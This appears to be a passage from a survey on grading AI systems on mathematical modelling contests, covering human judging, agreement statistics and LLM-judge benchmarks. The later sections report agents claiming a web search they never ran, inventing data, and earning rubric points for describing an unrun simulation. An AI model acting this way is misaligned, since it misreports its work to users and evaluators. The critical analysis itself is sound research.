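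The language models appear to have mostly sided with the minority. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 36.4% on the tennis problem, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's cheaper Flash model each scored 9.1%. Each score is an average over three runs, and one majority verdict and two minority verdicts would average 36.4%. If so, ten of the 12 runs found no momentum. These scores are among the lowest in the benchmark, but the statistics behind them may have been sound, which can't be checked without the systems' working.

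Wu and colleagues write that they exclude the tennis problem from any headline ranking because the human papers disagree. But the averages they report, 64.58% for GPT-6 Astra and 63.11% for Claude Fable 5.1, include it. If Fable 5.1 had answered "yes" instead of "no" in one more of its three runs, its average over all 18 problems would have risen by 1.5 points, just enough to put it in first place.

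### Whether freedom makes a task harder

People who regard contests as the harder test often point out that this freedom leaves the solver with more to decide. On the tennis problem, a team has to decide how to define momentum, how many points to measure it over, which matches to use and how to allow for the serve. It also has to justify these choices well enough to satisfy a sceptical coach.

The answer also has to be consistent with its own assumptions and findings. A team may allow for the advantage of serving when it measures who is playing better, then forget it when testing whether winning runs are random. Or it may conclude that there is no momentum, then advise coaches to exploit it. Neither mistake is possible on a question that asks for one number from a given formula.

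However, a solver who is free to choose the model can choose an easy one. In a forest fire problem, for example, a team can save work by assuming steady wind, unless the problem requires the wind to change every hour. A team can also write a plausible, generic report that would suit almost any problem. Liu and colleagues observed the first of these shortcuts in the agents of 2025, which often left out key assumptions and produced oversimplified models.

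Both arguments are partly right, because contest problems accept more answers than fixed-answer questions and give the solver less help. Accepting more answers can't by itself make a task harder, since a solver can still submit whatever would have been right under the narrower rule. But contest problems can still be much harder because the solver has to find a formulation. If COMAP had printed a complete, sound test for momentum with the tennis problem and told teams to use it or anything better, the teams would have had just as much freedom and a much easier task.

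How much a poor modelling choice lowers a team's score depends on the graders. If they accept any model with stated assumptions, the freedom to choose mostly makes the problem easier. But if they mark down a tennis model for ignoring the serve, the team has to judge which factors matter, which no fixed-answer question about tennis would have required.

In the results that Wu and colleagues report, GPT-6 Astra averaged 82.9% on the nine CUMCM problems, most of which have well-defined final numbers, and 46.2% on the nine MCM problems, which are more open. GPT-5.5 fell from 79.7% to 39.8%. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in difficulty, but the scores can't show how much, because they measure agreement with human papers and so fall when those papers disagree with one another. If the Outstanding tennis papers had split six to five, no verdict could have scored above 0.545, however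 good the analysis. Wu and colleagues also attribute many of the low scores to differences of scale and scope. For Juneau, Fable 5.1 gave its plan a sustainability score of 79.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the reference paper's plan scored about 1 on that paper's own scale.

An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would give the same systems three versions of the tennis problem: the original, one that suggests a sound model, and one that requires that model. The same judges would mark all the reports without knowing which system wrote them, and the experiment would only work if they noticed when a report ignored the serve. A rise in marks from the first version to the second would show how much of the difficulty lies in finding a model. Any further change from the second to the third would show the effect of being free to choose one.

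## How expert judges grade contest papers and how far they agree

The first judge to see an MCM/ICM paper has about 15 minutes to find its flaws. A paper on tennis that ignores the serve, for example, loses marks for the omission only if a judge notices it.

### From triage to the final round

MCM/ICM judging starts with triage, in which at least two judges read each paper quickly and score it. COMAP told volunteers for the 2026 contest to expect to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each paper, with less for weak papers and more for the first three, while a judge is still getting used to the scale. That is 24 to 36 seconds a page for a full 25-page paper. The combined scores put the paper in a category, and some of the weaker papers get no further reading. A screening round settles the papers that triage left unclear. More experienced judges then pick the Finalists and the Outstanding papers.

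*Results of the 2010 Mathematical Contest in Modeling* (Giordano, 2010) describes how triage judges scored papers on the summary and overall organisation. When two judges gave a paper very different scores, they conferred, and if they still disagreed, a third judge read it.

Fox (2002), in *Author-Judge's Commentary*, gives an older account of final judging, for a problem about how many tickets an airline should oversell. The final judges had not done the triage. They began with a calibration round on a scale from 1 to 7, then eliminated papers using the same scale. They then agreed on a 100-point scale, went through four or more longer rounds and discussed the last group of papers at length. Parker (2001), in *Judge's Commentary*, puts the reading time at 5 to 30 minutes, depending on the round, which is short even at the upper end by the standards of academic refereeing.

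Judges read quickly because the contest is so large. Two readings for each of the 32,213 teams in 2026 come to 64,426 readings, or more than 13,000 hours of work. New judges usually take 30 to 50 papers and get $10 for each. If every judge took 50, triage would need almost 1,300 judges.

According to COMAP's *MCM/ICM Frequently Asked Questions*, the judges are mathematicians, mathematics educators and people in related fields. Giordano's list for 2010 is mostly university mathematicians and engineers, with some judges from the US National Security Agency and one from Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. The people who wrote the problems also sat on the final panels. COMAP now recruits more widely, and in *Want to Give Back?* (2026), Williams forwarded COMAP's call for judges to members of INFORMS, the American society for operations research, and promised them written guidance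 and training on the specific problem.

Before triage, judges can hear their problem's head judge explain what the problem requires and what to expect from the papers, and they may go through some sample papers. The American Statistical Association's 2020 call for volunteers, *Triage Judges Needed for COMAP Modeling Contest*, also offered guidelines, example papers and an online training session.

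COMAP lets team advisors triage papers only on problems that their own teams did not choose. Papers carry a control number and no names. COMAP refuses all requests to judge a paper again, so a team whose paper gets two unsympathetic readers cannot appeal.

Most teams learn only their award level, not their scores. In 2026 COMAP piloted written feedback for about 35% of teams, chosen at random. According to COMAP's *MCM/ICM Feedback Pilot Program* (2026), the reports draw on the judges' own input and are not generated by AI, and COMAP does not yet offer them to every team because of the work involved.

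Judges give papers one of five awards. Successful Participant papers show a real effort but have gaps or weaknesses. Honorable Mention papers do above-average work on all the requirements, and Meritorious papers are excellent in many respects. Finalist papers reach the last round, from which the judges pick the best as Outstanding. The table gives the award numbers for two 2026 problems, from COMAP's *2026 MCM Problem B Results* (2026) and *2026 ICM Problem E Results* (2026), and for the whole 2010 MCM, from Giordano.

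| | Moon colony, 2026 | Solar shading, 2026 | Whole MCM, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 6 (0.1%) | 3 (0.2%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| Finalist | 120 (2.3%) | 26 (1.6%) | 12 (0.5%) |
| Meritorious | 329 (6.3%) | 117 (7.1%) | 431 (19.1%) |
| Honorable Mention | 1,206 (23.2%) | 392 (23.8%) | 542 (24.0%) |
| Successful Participant | 3,446 (66.3%) | 1,086 (65.9%) | 1,245 (55.2%) |
| None of these | 87 (1.7%) | 25 (1.5%) | 15 (0.7%) |
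| All teams | 5,194 | 1,649 | 2,254 |

On the Moon colony problem, about one paper in 866 was Outstanding.

### What lifts a paper and what sinks it

The summary is the first and most important part of a contest paper. COMAP warns teams that judges are unlikely to read much beyond a badly constructed one. *20 Years of Good Advice*, a digest of judges' comments by Driscoll, Griggs and colleagues, confirms that a weak summary can eliminate an otherwise strong paper in the early rounds. Judges want the summary to give the results and the recommendation, but many teams supply a list of techniques or a copy of their introduction instead.

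Most papers handle assumptions poorly. Fox found the justification of assumptions to be the weakest section in all the overbooking papers, including many of the Outstanding ones, and many teams skipped it. Most teams gave each ticket-holder a fixed probability of turning up. This usually means assuming that passengers turn up independently of one another, which is doubtful for families and for people on the same late connection. A judge can accept this simplification, but wants to see that the team knew it was making one. Driscoll and colleagues add that papers in the final round explained how each assumption affected the model and did not assume away the difficult part of the problem.

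Judges also look for validation (checking the model against something outside it) and sensitivity analysis (testing how its results change with its parameters). The 2001 problem was about evacuating the South Carolina coast before a hurricane. Parker says that an Outstanding paper had, at minimum, to address all six questions, include every required element, such as a newspaper article, and validate its model in some way. One Outstanding team, from Lawrence Technological University, ran its simulation on the real evacuation of 1999. Another won praise for its sensitivity analysis. The judges of a school-level contest took the same view in the International Mathematical Modeling Challenge's *2015 Judges Commentary* (2015). They gave a Meritorious award to a team that had collected data by hand from a film to test its model.

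Advanced mathematics earns less credit than students may expect. Some evacuation papers started from a partial differential equation, derived the density of cars that gives the greatest flow, and used it to calculate the evacuation time. If they gave no plan for keeping traffic at that density, Parker thought they had missed the point of the contest. Teams needed a realistic way of regulating traffic to be rated above Successful Participant. Judges also saw little difference between deriving the flow equations and taking them from a book, as long as the team understood them. But Fox reports that copying without credit critically hurt many papers.

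Fox and Parker both warn that Outstanding papers contain mistakes, including mathematical ones. No paper on the overbooking problem analysed every element of it. The judges weigh strengths against weaknesses and compare papers with each other, so an Outstanding award does not guarantee that a paper's numbers are right.

The judges never run a team's code, and Driscoll and colleagues, who are judges themselves, tell teams to show in the paper that the code ran and produced the information the team wanted. They also admit that an occasional "snow job", a paper that buries the reader in variables and equations, may reach the later rounds.

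The CUMCM charter lists correct results as a criterion, along with reasonable assumptions, creative modelling and clear writing. Two judges can check correctness in the dragon-dance problem by comparing a team's speed with the same number, but correctness is much less help in judging a tourism plan for Juneau. CUMCM judges therefore probably agree more closely than MCM/ICM judges, at least on the more determinate problems, but this is a guess.

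### Eight judges and a hundred papers

COMAP once set its own judging problem as a contest question, MCM 1996 Problem B. Teams had to design a scheme for a contest with 100 papers, eight judges and three prizes, so that all three winners come from the six best papers and each judge reads as few papers as possible. Having every judge read every paper would take 800 readings.

Perfect judges would need far fewer readings. Eight judges each read a pile of 12 or 13 papers and pass on the best three. Each of the three best papers overall gets through, because at most two papers in its pile can be better. That leaves 24 papers after 100 readings. One of the judges then reads the 21 papers from the other piles and picks the three winners. This takes 121 readings in total and selects exactly the three best papers, which is more than the problem requires.

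The scheme works because the problem allows teams to assume that all the judges would agree on one true order of merit. Real judges make mistakes. Suppose each of the three best papers has a 10% chance of being left out of a judge's chosen three in the first round. Nobody reads a rejected paper again, so the mistake would go unnoticed. A second judge for each pile cuts the risk to 1%, if a paper is dropped only when both judges reject it and their mistakes are independent. But the first round then takes 200 readings, and up to 48 papers go through instead of 24, because the two judges may choose different papers.

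In the problem, judges also differ in severity, with one averaging 70 points and another 80. Subtracting each judge's average from their scores corrects for this fairly only if the piles are equally good, and small piles often are not. If the papers' true marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of a random pile of 12 will typically differ from the overall average by about 3 points, compared with about 1.6 for a pile of 40. A judge with a strong pile would look generous, and the correction would unfairly lower the scores of the papers in it.

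The Fall 1996 issue of COMAP's magazine, the *UMAP Journal* (17.3, edited by Campbell), includes papers on the problem, two of which are titled "Select the Winners Fast" and "The Inconsistent Judge". The difficulty is selecting the winners quickly while allowing for inconsistent judging.

### Measuring agreement

Reliability is how closely repeated gradings of the same reports agree. Counting identical scores is a poor way to measure it, because two judges who give nearly everything 7 out of 10 will match most of the time while barely distinguishing between the reports. The intraclass correlation (ICC) avoids this problem by estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from the reports and how much from the judges.

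There are several versions. ICC(2,1) treats the judges as a sample from a larger pool (the "2") and estimates the reliability of a single judge's score (the "1"). All the judges must grade all the reports. For n reports and k judges,

ICC(2,1) = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + k(C − E)/n).

R measures how much the reports differ. It is k times the sum of the squared differences between each report's average score and the overall average, divided by n − 1. C measures how much the judges differ. It is n times the sum of the squared differences between each judge's average score and the overall average, divided by k − 1. E is the remaining variation divided by (n − 1)(k − 1).

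Take four reports. One judge gives them 8, 6, 4 and 2, and another gives 7, 5, 3 and 1. The reports' averages are 7.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5, and the overall average is 4.5. So R = 2 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/3 = 13.33. The judges' averages are 5 and 4, so C = 4 × (0.25 + 0.25)/1 = 2. Nothing is left over, because the second judge is always exactly one point lower, so E = 0. The result is

13.33 / (13.33 + 2 × 2/4) = 0.93.

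If the second judge instead gives every report 8, the reports' averages become 8, 7, 6 and 5, and R falls to 3.33. The leftover variation E is also 3.33, so the top of the formula is zero, and so is the ICC. The two judges gave the first report the same score, but the second judge's scores carry no information about which report is better.

In the first example, the judges agree perfectly on the order, but the ICC is below 1 because ICC(2,1) counts a difference in severity as disagreement. A related version that ignores severity and measures only consistency would give 1. Which version is appropriate depends on how the scores are used. The one-point difference in severity is harmless if both judges grade every report and only the order matters. But if each report gets only one judge, a team that draws the stricter judge loses a point regardless of the quality of its report.

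A high ICC also does not show that the judges reward the right things. Two judges who both graded by the beauty of the graphs could reach 0.93. The ICC does not measure validity, which is whether a score supports the claim that someone makes from it.

### What extra readers add

Averaging several judges makes the result more reliable, because some of their errors cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula says by how much. If a single reading has reliability r, the average of k readings has reliability

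kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Suppose a single reading has a reliability of 0.5, a hypothetical figure because nobody has published the real one for the MCM/ICM. The combined score from two readers would then have a reliability of 1/1.5 = 0.67, and the score from four would have 2/2.5 = 0.8. Reaching 0.9 would take nine readers. For the Moon colony problem alone, going from two readers per paper to nine would raise the number of readings from 10,388 to 46,746, and the cost from about $104,000 to $467,000 at COMAP's rate.

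Whether that would be worth the money depends on where the judges set the cut. If the quality of papers and each reader's error follow bell curves of the same width, a single read has a reliability of 0.5. Under that assumption, the table gives the chance that a paper better than about 98% of the field survives a cut.

| Readers | Cut keeps the top half | Cut keeps the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 57% |
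| 2 | 99.8% | 73% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

Hasty reading eliminates few very good papers when the cut is generous, but with a strict cut two readers eliminate more than a quarter of them. This is a good reason for a triage round to remove only the clearly weaker papers and leave finer distinctions to readers with more time.

COMAP's triage was that generous at the start of the century. Parker told teams that a submitted paper had about a 43% chance of finishing above Successful Participant, and about an 80% chance once it had survived triage. If papers that failed triage could not finish above that level, about 54% survived (0.43/0.80). Fox puts the share at roughly half. Two thirds of papers now finish as Successful Participants, so the triage cutoff may have changed.

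The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the readers are equally good and that their errors are independent. Contest judges all listen to the same head judge, which probably raises their agreement. But if the head judge overlooks the advantage of serving in tennis, many judges may overlook it too, and adding readers won't correct a mistake that they share. Similarly, if a well-written summary leads every judge to score the paper a little too high, averaging nine scores won't remove that bias.

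### How far contest judges agree

No one appears to have published a measurement of agreement among the judges of any of the three big modelling contests. COMAP could produce one with little effort, because at least two triage judges have scored every paper. It would need the scores from before the judges conferred, since scores are no longer independent once judges have discussed a paper. It would also need a different version of the ICC, because different pairs of judges read different papers.

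In a judge's commentary on the 2002 overbooking problem, Fox writes that one of the six Outstanding papers, from Duke University, was the first in many years that every judge who read it rated Outstanding. This suggests that for years before then, every paper that won the highest award had at least one reader who rated it lower.

Judges can be quite dependable in separating Finalists from Successful Participants even if luck plays a large part in how they choose among the Finalists, because reliability depends on how much the papers differ as well as on how carefully the judges read. In its simplest form, reliability is the variance in true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the judges' errors. If quality has a variance of 4 across the whole field and errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. Among the Finalists, whose papers are all good, the variance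 in quality might be only 0.25. The same judges reading with the same care would then have a reliability of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

Parker's figures give another, weaker hint of how far judges agree. About a fifth of the papers that passed triage in 2001 were finally graded Successful Participant. Triage judges had deliberately passed some of these as borderline papers, so this share is not an error rate. The figures also can't show how many good papers were wrongly rejected at triage, because the final judges never saw the rejected papers. COMAP could estimate that number by including a random sample of rejected papers in the final round.

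The closest large experiment on agreement between judges comes from academic conferences. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two committees that did not know each other's decisions. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. At the conference's acceptance rate of about 22.5%, two committees choosing papers at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.225 × 0.775, or 35%. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23%.

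NeurIPS reviewers are specialists who have weeks to read a few papers each, and authors can reply to their criticisms. A triage judge has minutes and may know little about a topic such as space elevators, which should make contest judges agree less. But the contest papers on a given problem all answer the same question, and they range from unfinished student work to nearly professional work, which makes them easier to rank than research papers on unrelated topics. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the NeurIPS figures should not be used to estimate agreement in the MCM/ICM. They do make it unsafe to assume that a panel of experts would choose the same winners twice.

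### A place in the field and a score on a scale

An MCM/ICM award mostly reflects how a paper ranks among that year's papers. COMAP's *Contest Rules, Registration and Instructions* states that there is no passing score and defines Outstanding papers as those at the highest level "relative to the contest submissions". In 2026, the shares of each award were almost the same for the Moon colony and solar shading problems, which would be unlikely if judges had applied a fixed standard to different teams working on unrelated problems. The definitions of the lower levels do read more like absolute standards. A Meritorious paper, for example, addresses all the requirements in a well-supported way.

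The meaning of a given label has changed over the years. In 2010 the top 20% of MCM papers were rated Meritorious or better, compared with the top 9% on the Moon colony problem in 2026. A paper better than 85% of its rivals would have been Meritorious in 2010 but an Honorable Mention on the 2026 problem. The standard of the papers may also have changed, particularly now that teams can use language models. To find out, judges would have to grade some papers from 2010 mixed in with new ones.

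The share of papers rated Outstanding also varies between problems in the same year. In 2026, by COMAP's count, six of the 8,574 papers on smartphone batteries were Outstanding (one in 1,429), compared with four of the 1,776 papers on the effects of generative AI on careers (one in 444).

Awarding prizes only requires a ranking. When the same judges compare the same papers, their severity matters less, and no one has to decide what a score of 7 means. Researchers who test language models usually want an absolute score, so they can compare systems tested a year apart or on different problems. A 7 must then mean the same thing each time, which requires judges of constant severity or some papers of known standard that every panel grades.

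If an expert reads a report on its own and gives it 8 out of 10, that mark can't be converted into a contest award, because the award depends on how good the other papers were. To claim that a system's report would have been Meritorious, someone has to mix it with a fair sample of that year's papers, grade them all without telling the judges which one is the system's, and see where the judges place it.

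## Language models as judges of modelling reports

Researchers would need a willing contest and a lot of judges' time to place a system's report, unlabelled, among a year's contest papers. Most have instead used an LLM judge, a language model that receives the report and a rubric and returns scores, because their experiments produce so many reports. Qian and colleagues tested seven language models in three set-ups on 68 problems, which makes 1,428 reports. Two triage readings of each, at COMAP's pace of 10 to 15 minutes a reading, would take around 600 hours and cost $28,560 at $10 a reading. Every new system would need another round, preferably with the same judges.

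Having a language model read a report costs far less. Liu and colleagues paid about $3.65 per million tokens (words or parts of words) to run OpenAI's GPT-4o, so one reading of a 20,000-token report would cost about 7 cents.

Both studies date from 2025, and the models they tested are now far behind the best. Their scores are out of date, but later researchers have kept their scoring method.

### MM-Agent and the 11.88% gain

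Liu and colleagues compiled MM-Bench, a collection of 111 MCM/ICM problems, and built a scaffold called MM-Agent. They tested MM-Agent on 32 problems from 2021 to 2025 and reported the 2025 results separately, in case the older problems were in the models' training data. GPT-4o scored each report from 1 to 10 under the benchmark's four headings.

For comparison, it also scored papers by human teams that had won an Honorable Mention or better. Liu and colleagues call these papers expert solutions, but that label overstates their quality, because nearly a third of all teams won at least an Honorable Mention on the 2026 Moon colony problem.

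The table gives some of the scores for 2021–2024. DS-Agent is a scaffold that other researchers built for data science.

| | Analysis | Rigour | Practicality | Results and bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 9.04 | 6.20 | 8.79 | 7.62 | 7.91 |
| GPT-4o alone | 7.62 | 3.86 | 8.48 | 5.17 | 6.28 |
| DS-Agent with GPT-4o | 8.18 | 7.08 | 8.72 | 7.47 | 7.86 |
| MM-Agent with GPT-4o | 9.15 | 7.28 | 9.00 | 8.44 | 8.47 (printed as 8.85) |
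| MM-Agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 9.54 | 8.25 | 9.06 | 8.54 | 8.85 |

The headline result is that MM-Agent improved on the human papers by 11.88% while taking only 15 minutes and $0.88 per problem "using GPT-4o". The percentage comes from dividing 8.85, the overall score listed for GPT-4o, by 7.91. But the four scores in the GPT-4o row average 8.47. Every other overall score for 2021–2024 is the average of its row, and 8.85 is the correct average for DeepSeek-R1, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong row.

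With GPT-4o, the gain over the human papers was therefore about 7%, and about 4% on the 2025 problems. The 11.88% gain came with DeepSeek-R1, which took about two hours per problem rather than 15 minutes, but cost less ($0.56). Liu and colleagues repeated the original claim in their NeurIPS 2025 abstract.

MM-Agent's 7% gain over human teams would still be impressive if the scores accurately measured the quality of the reports. Most of the gain comes from the scores for rigour and analysis of results. For rigour, the judge checks whether the report states its assumptions clearly and justifies them. MM-Agent writes every report to a fixed outline with a separate section for justifying the assumptions, which is the part that Fox found weakest in human papers. Its advantage may therefore be real, or may show only that the outline matches the rubric. The practicality scores do little to separate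 the 11 entrants, which all scored between 8.48 and 9.06, including GPT-4o with no scaffold.

Liu and colleagues also ran the MM-Agent scaffold on OptiBench, a set of optimisation problems with known answers, after switching off the part that divides a problem into subtasks. GPT-4o alone got 66.8% right, and MM-Agent with GPT-4o got 68.8%. The gain was much larger on modelling reports, where the full scaffold raised GPT-4o's score by about a third. A scaffold could well help more with an open-ended problem, where there is more to organise, but a judge that gives higher scores to well-organised reports would produce the same pattern.

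People graded some of the reports too. The graders had each won at least an Honorable Mention, and they put MM-Agent first under all four headings. However, the results cover only MM-Agent and three rival scaffolds, with no human papers among them. The claim that MM-Agent beat human teams therefore rests on GPT-4o's scores alone. (Two student teams also used MM-Agent in the 2025 contest, but their papers were joint work.)

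Liu and colleagues checked the judge by correlating graders' rankings of reports on the 2025 problems. A correlation of 1 means two graders ranked the reports in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| | Analysis | Rigour | Practicality | Results and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human graders | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o and human graders | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

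These figures are respectable, but they come from a single year's contest, which has only six problems. The 0.48 for rigour gives reason to doubt the human graders too, since MM-Agent gained most over the human papers on rigour. The correlations compare only rankings, so they cannot show whether GPT-4o marks more harshly or more leniently than the experts. When Liu, Huang and colleagues later tested the MM-Bench rubric against experts' scores, they found almost no agreement.

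### One model in several roles

Qian and colleagues call their 68 problems ModelingBench, their scaffold ModelingAgent and their judge ModelingJudge. The judge is again GPT-4o, but it reads each report in four roles. Two of the roles, an expert in mathematical modelling and an expert in data analysis, are the same for every problem. The other two are specialists suited to the problem, such as an environmental scientist for a problem about forests and carbon.

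In each role, GPT-4o scores how well the report grounds its modelling, data and analysis, and how innovative it is. The report's structure and completeness, meaning whether it covers everything the problem asked for, are scored in separate readings. The final score is the unweighted average of the six scores, out of 100.

The four experts resemble a contest panel, but they are all GPT-4o with different instructions. If GPT-4o tends to miss a certain kind of mistake, it will probably miss it in all four roles.

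The grading instructions are strict. Each of the four quality headings has five parts, and each part starts at 0 and can rise only if the judge, GPT-4o, cites specific evidence. A report that does not document its data sources can get no more than 0.25 out of 1 for its data. According to the instructions, most solutions should score between 0.25 and 0.50. Even so, the best system averaged 92 out of 100 for modelling over the whole benchmark, and the award-winning human papers averaged 80. Either nearly all of these reports were exceptional or GPT-4o did not follow the scale.

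That system was ModelingAgent running on DeepSeek-Chat. It scored 82.42 overall, 2.2 points below the human papers' 84.63. Qian and colleagues reproduce one of the human papers and describe it as a winner of the contest's highest award. In their introduction they give the gap as around 10%, which is too large for the best system but roughly right for ModelingAgent's average over all seven models, 73.5, and its score with GPT-4o, 73.08.

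Even the order of the top two depends on how the six scores are combined. The human papers led on structure (96 against 89) and completeness (99 against 88), but on the four quality headings alone, DeepSeek-Chat's reports averaged 79.5 and the human papers 78.2. If the judge's scores can be trusted, DeepSeek-Chat's modelling was slightly better than that of the human papers.

### What human readers preferred

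Qian and colleagues also asked 12 volunteers to rank solutions to the same problem without knowing the source of each one. The volunteers had studied computer science or mathematics, and 60% had taken part in modelling competitions. They read the sections on building and applying the model, and the exercise took about 10 minutes. In the first comparison, all seven language models used ModelingAgent.

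| Model | Score from ModelingJudge | Share of first places from volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 82.42 | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.92 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.05 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 73.08 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.45 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 70.22 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 59.45 | 0% |

Qian and colleagues take this as support for ModelingJudge, though it supports the judge only at the bottom of the table. The volunteers never put either of the two lowest scorers first, but ModelingJudge's top scorer got only 4% of first places. That is probably a single vote, because the percentages fit a total of 24 rankings. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.5.

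In the second comparison, volunteers ranked a human paper against reports from three ways of using GPT-4o: a single prompt, a simple agent with tools, and ModelingAgent. ModelingAgent got 46% of first places and the human papers got 42%, which would be 11 votes to 10 if there were 24 votes. Its lead was wider, at 21 to 16, when second places were included. ModelingJudge had scored the same system 11.6 points below the human papers. This disagreement is hard to interpret because ModelingJudge was given whole reports, while the volunteers read parts of them in a hurry.

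Finally, the volunteers saw the same four solutions and tried to pick the one by a human team. They were wrong more than half the time, which Qian and colleagues describe as passing a Turing test, a test of whether people can tell a machine from a person. But random guessing among four solutions would be wrong 75% of the time. If the volunteers were wrong only slightly more than half the time, they found the human paper almost twice as often as chance. So in 2025 machine-written modelling could pass as human, though readers could often tell the difference.

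### What a reader of the report can miss

Like a contest judge, an LLM judge that reads only the report cannot check the code or the data.

*Sci-Mind* provides the clearest evidence of how much this matters. It describes a scaffold from March 2026 in which one role proposes models, another criticises them as unworkable with the available data, and a store of past solutions supplies code to adapt. The researchers scored it as MM-Bench does and separately recorded how often its code ran without an error. They then removed parts of the scaffold one at a time. All the versions below used GPT-4o.

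| Version | Code ran | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 96.4% | 9.14 |
| Without the debate between roles | 94.0% | 8.46 |
| Without the store of past solutions | 55.2% | 8.40 |

The last version failed to produce working code for nearly half of the problems, yet its reports scored 8.40 out of 10. That is almost the same score as the version whose code nearly always ran, and higher than the 8.32 that *Sci-Mind* gives for human papers. The judge did take off some marks, since the complete system scored higher. But a contest team whose program crashed would have no results to report, so 8.40 is a very good score when nearly half of the reports lack working code. Code that runs can also be wrong, so even the complete system, whose code ran 96.4% of the time, may have done the intended computation less often than that.

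*Sci-Mind* also seems to have miscopied the scores for human papers. It lists them as 9.04, 7.91, 7.42 and 8.92. All four numbers appear in the human row of Liu and colleagues' table, but only the 9.04 is under the same heading there. The 7.91, for example, is their overall average, but *Sci-Mind* gives it as the score for rigour. Its figures for several older systems also match that table with a column missing, although it presents the scores as averages of three evaluation runs. *Sci-Mind* reports that its system beat people by the widest margin on practicality, 9.15 against 7.42, and suggests that the system checks its work against the data more thoroughly. That finding does not hold, because Liu and colleagues' human papers scored 8.79 and 8.92 on practicality.

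A judge can also miss unsupported numbers. Qian and colleagues list errors they saw in ModelingAgent's runs. In one, the data-finding role could not reach the web and used 3.18 metres as an "educated guess". In another, it announced a web search but never ran one. ModelingJudge's rubric gives invented data a score of 0, but the judge can apply this only if the report states that the data were invented or the number looks wrong.

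The judge can also overlook visible departures from the task. Liu and colleagues reproduce the opening of MM-Agent's report on the 2024 tennis problem. The summary names a Bayesian network, a forecasting method called ARIMA, cross-validation and sensitivity analysis, but gives no results from any of them and does not tell the coach whether momentum exists. It says it will use players' confidence and stress levels, which a record of points does not contain, so the system had to infer them from the play. The report is 34 pages long, although COMAP's limit is 25.

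COMAP's judges warn against this kind of summary, and it might well have eliminated the paper in triage. Liu and colleagues do not give the paper's score, but the MM-Bench rubric has no heading for the summary or for following the rules. ModelingJudge's completeness score does cover one kind of departure from the rules, and it is one of the two scores on which people were clearly ahead.

Researchers could remove much of this blind spot by giving the judge the code, the error messages and the record of every search, which the scaffold keeps and contest judges don't have. The judge could then check whether a reported test took place.

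### Biases in the scores

Some errors by LLM judges are systematic, so repeating the grading does not remove them. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites several studies of mathematical proofs in which LLM judges favoured their own output (self-preference) and showed other distortions. It warns that these biases can make comparisons between models unreliable.

GPT-4o does not seem to have scored its own reports more generously than those of other models. It gave MM-Agent a higher score with DeepSeek-R1 than with GPT-4o, and ModelingAgent with GPT-4o came fourth out of seven. It might still score machine prose in general above human prose, which would matter more for any claim that an agent beat human teams. The volunteers rated ModelingAgent more favourably than GPT-4o did, which suggests otherwise, but 24 hasty rankings are weak evidence.

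LLM judges in other fields also tend to reward length and fluency beyond what the content deserves. This matters here because a language model can easily produce 34 fluent pages, and none of the scores above is adjusted for length. QwQ-32B's result as a simple agent with tools suggests that a report's presentation can be much better than its substance. It scored 94 for structure, close to the human papers' 96, but only 65 overall. ModelingJudge did at least score presentation and substance separately. A direct test would be to have a language model rewrite award-winning papers in its own style, or pad them by ten pages, without changing the mathematics. If the new versions score higher than the originals, the judge is rewarding style or length.

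A scaffold can make such biases worse by tailoring reports to the judge's criteria. Qian and colleagues based the criteria for both ModelingJudge and the critic that scores ModelingAgent's drafts on COMAP judges' commentaries. In one of their examples, the critic gave 12 points out of 15 to a proposal to use "risk assessment models" in a feasibility study. The system then added Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates risks by running a model many times with random inputs, and the score rose to 14. The system had not yet run the simulation, so the extra points were for describing it. Students also write for their judges, but they cannot ask them to mark every draft.

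### The case for LLM judges

The first argument for LLM judges is that they are cheap. ModelingJudge reads a report up to 18 times (four roles under four headings, plus the two separate readings), which would cost about $1.30 for a 20,000-token report at the price Liu and colleagues paid. This makes it possible to run experiments that need more grading than a panel of experts would agree to do, such as *Sci-Mind*'s removal of one part at a time over 111 problems.

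LLM judges are also repeatable, which is an advantage for reliability, though not for validity. *Sci-Mind* evaluated each problem three times, and the scores of its complete system typically varied by only about 0.1 on the 10-point scale. Another group can use the same judge with the same rubric a year later, as long as the company that runs the model has not withdrawn it, whereas contest judges change every year.

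The third part of the case is that LLM judges match human preferences to some extent. In Qian and colleagues' study, the judge's rankings matched the volunteers' where the differences were large. Of the three ways of using GPT-4o, both rankings put the single prompt last, the simple agent next and ModelingAgent well ahead, and both had the same two models as the weakest. The rankings differed on which of the better models was best and on how ModelingAgent compared with award-winning papers. On this evidence, a developer can use an LLM judge to show that a scaffold has improved a lot, but not to establish that a system has overtaken human teams by a few per cent.

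GPT-4o was also an early judge, and current models are much better at mathematics and at finding errors in other people's work. They may well be better judges of modelling reports, but the reports have improved too, so judges need to be better than before. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Tidler, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that some apparent plateaus in benchmark scores come from the judge's errors and not from a limit on the systems' abilities. It also reports that researchers have begun to treat judges as measuring instruments whose reliability must itself be tested.

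### Official rubrics and human checks

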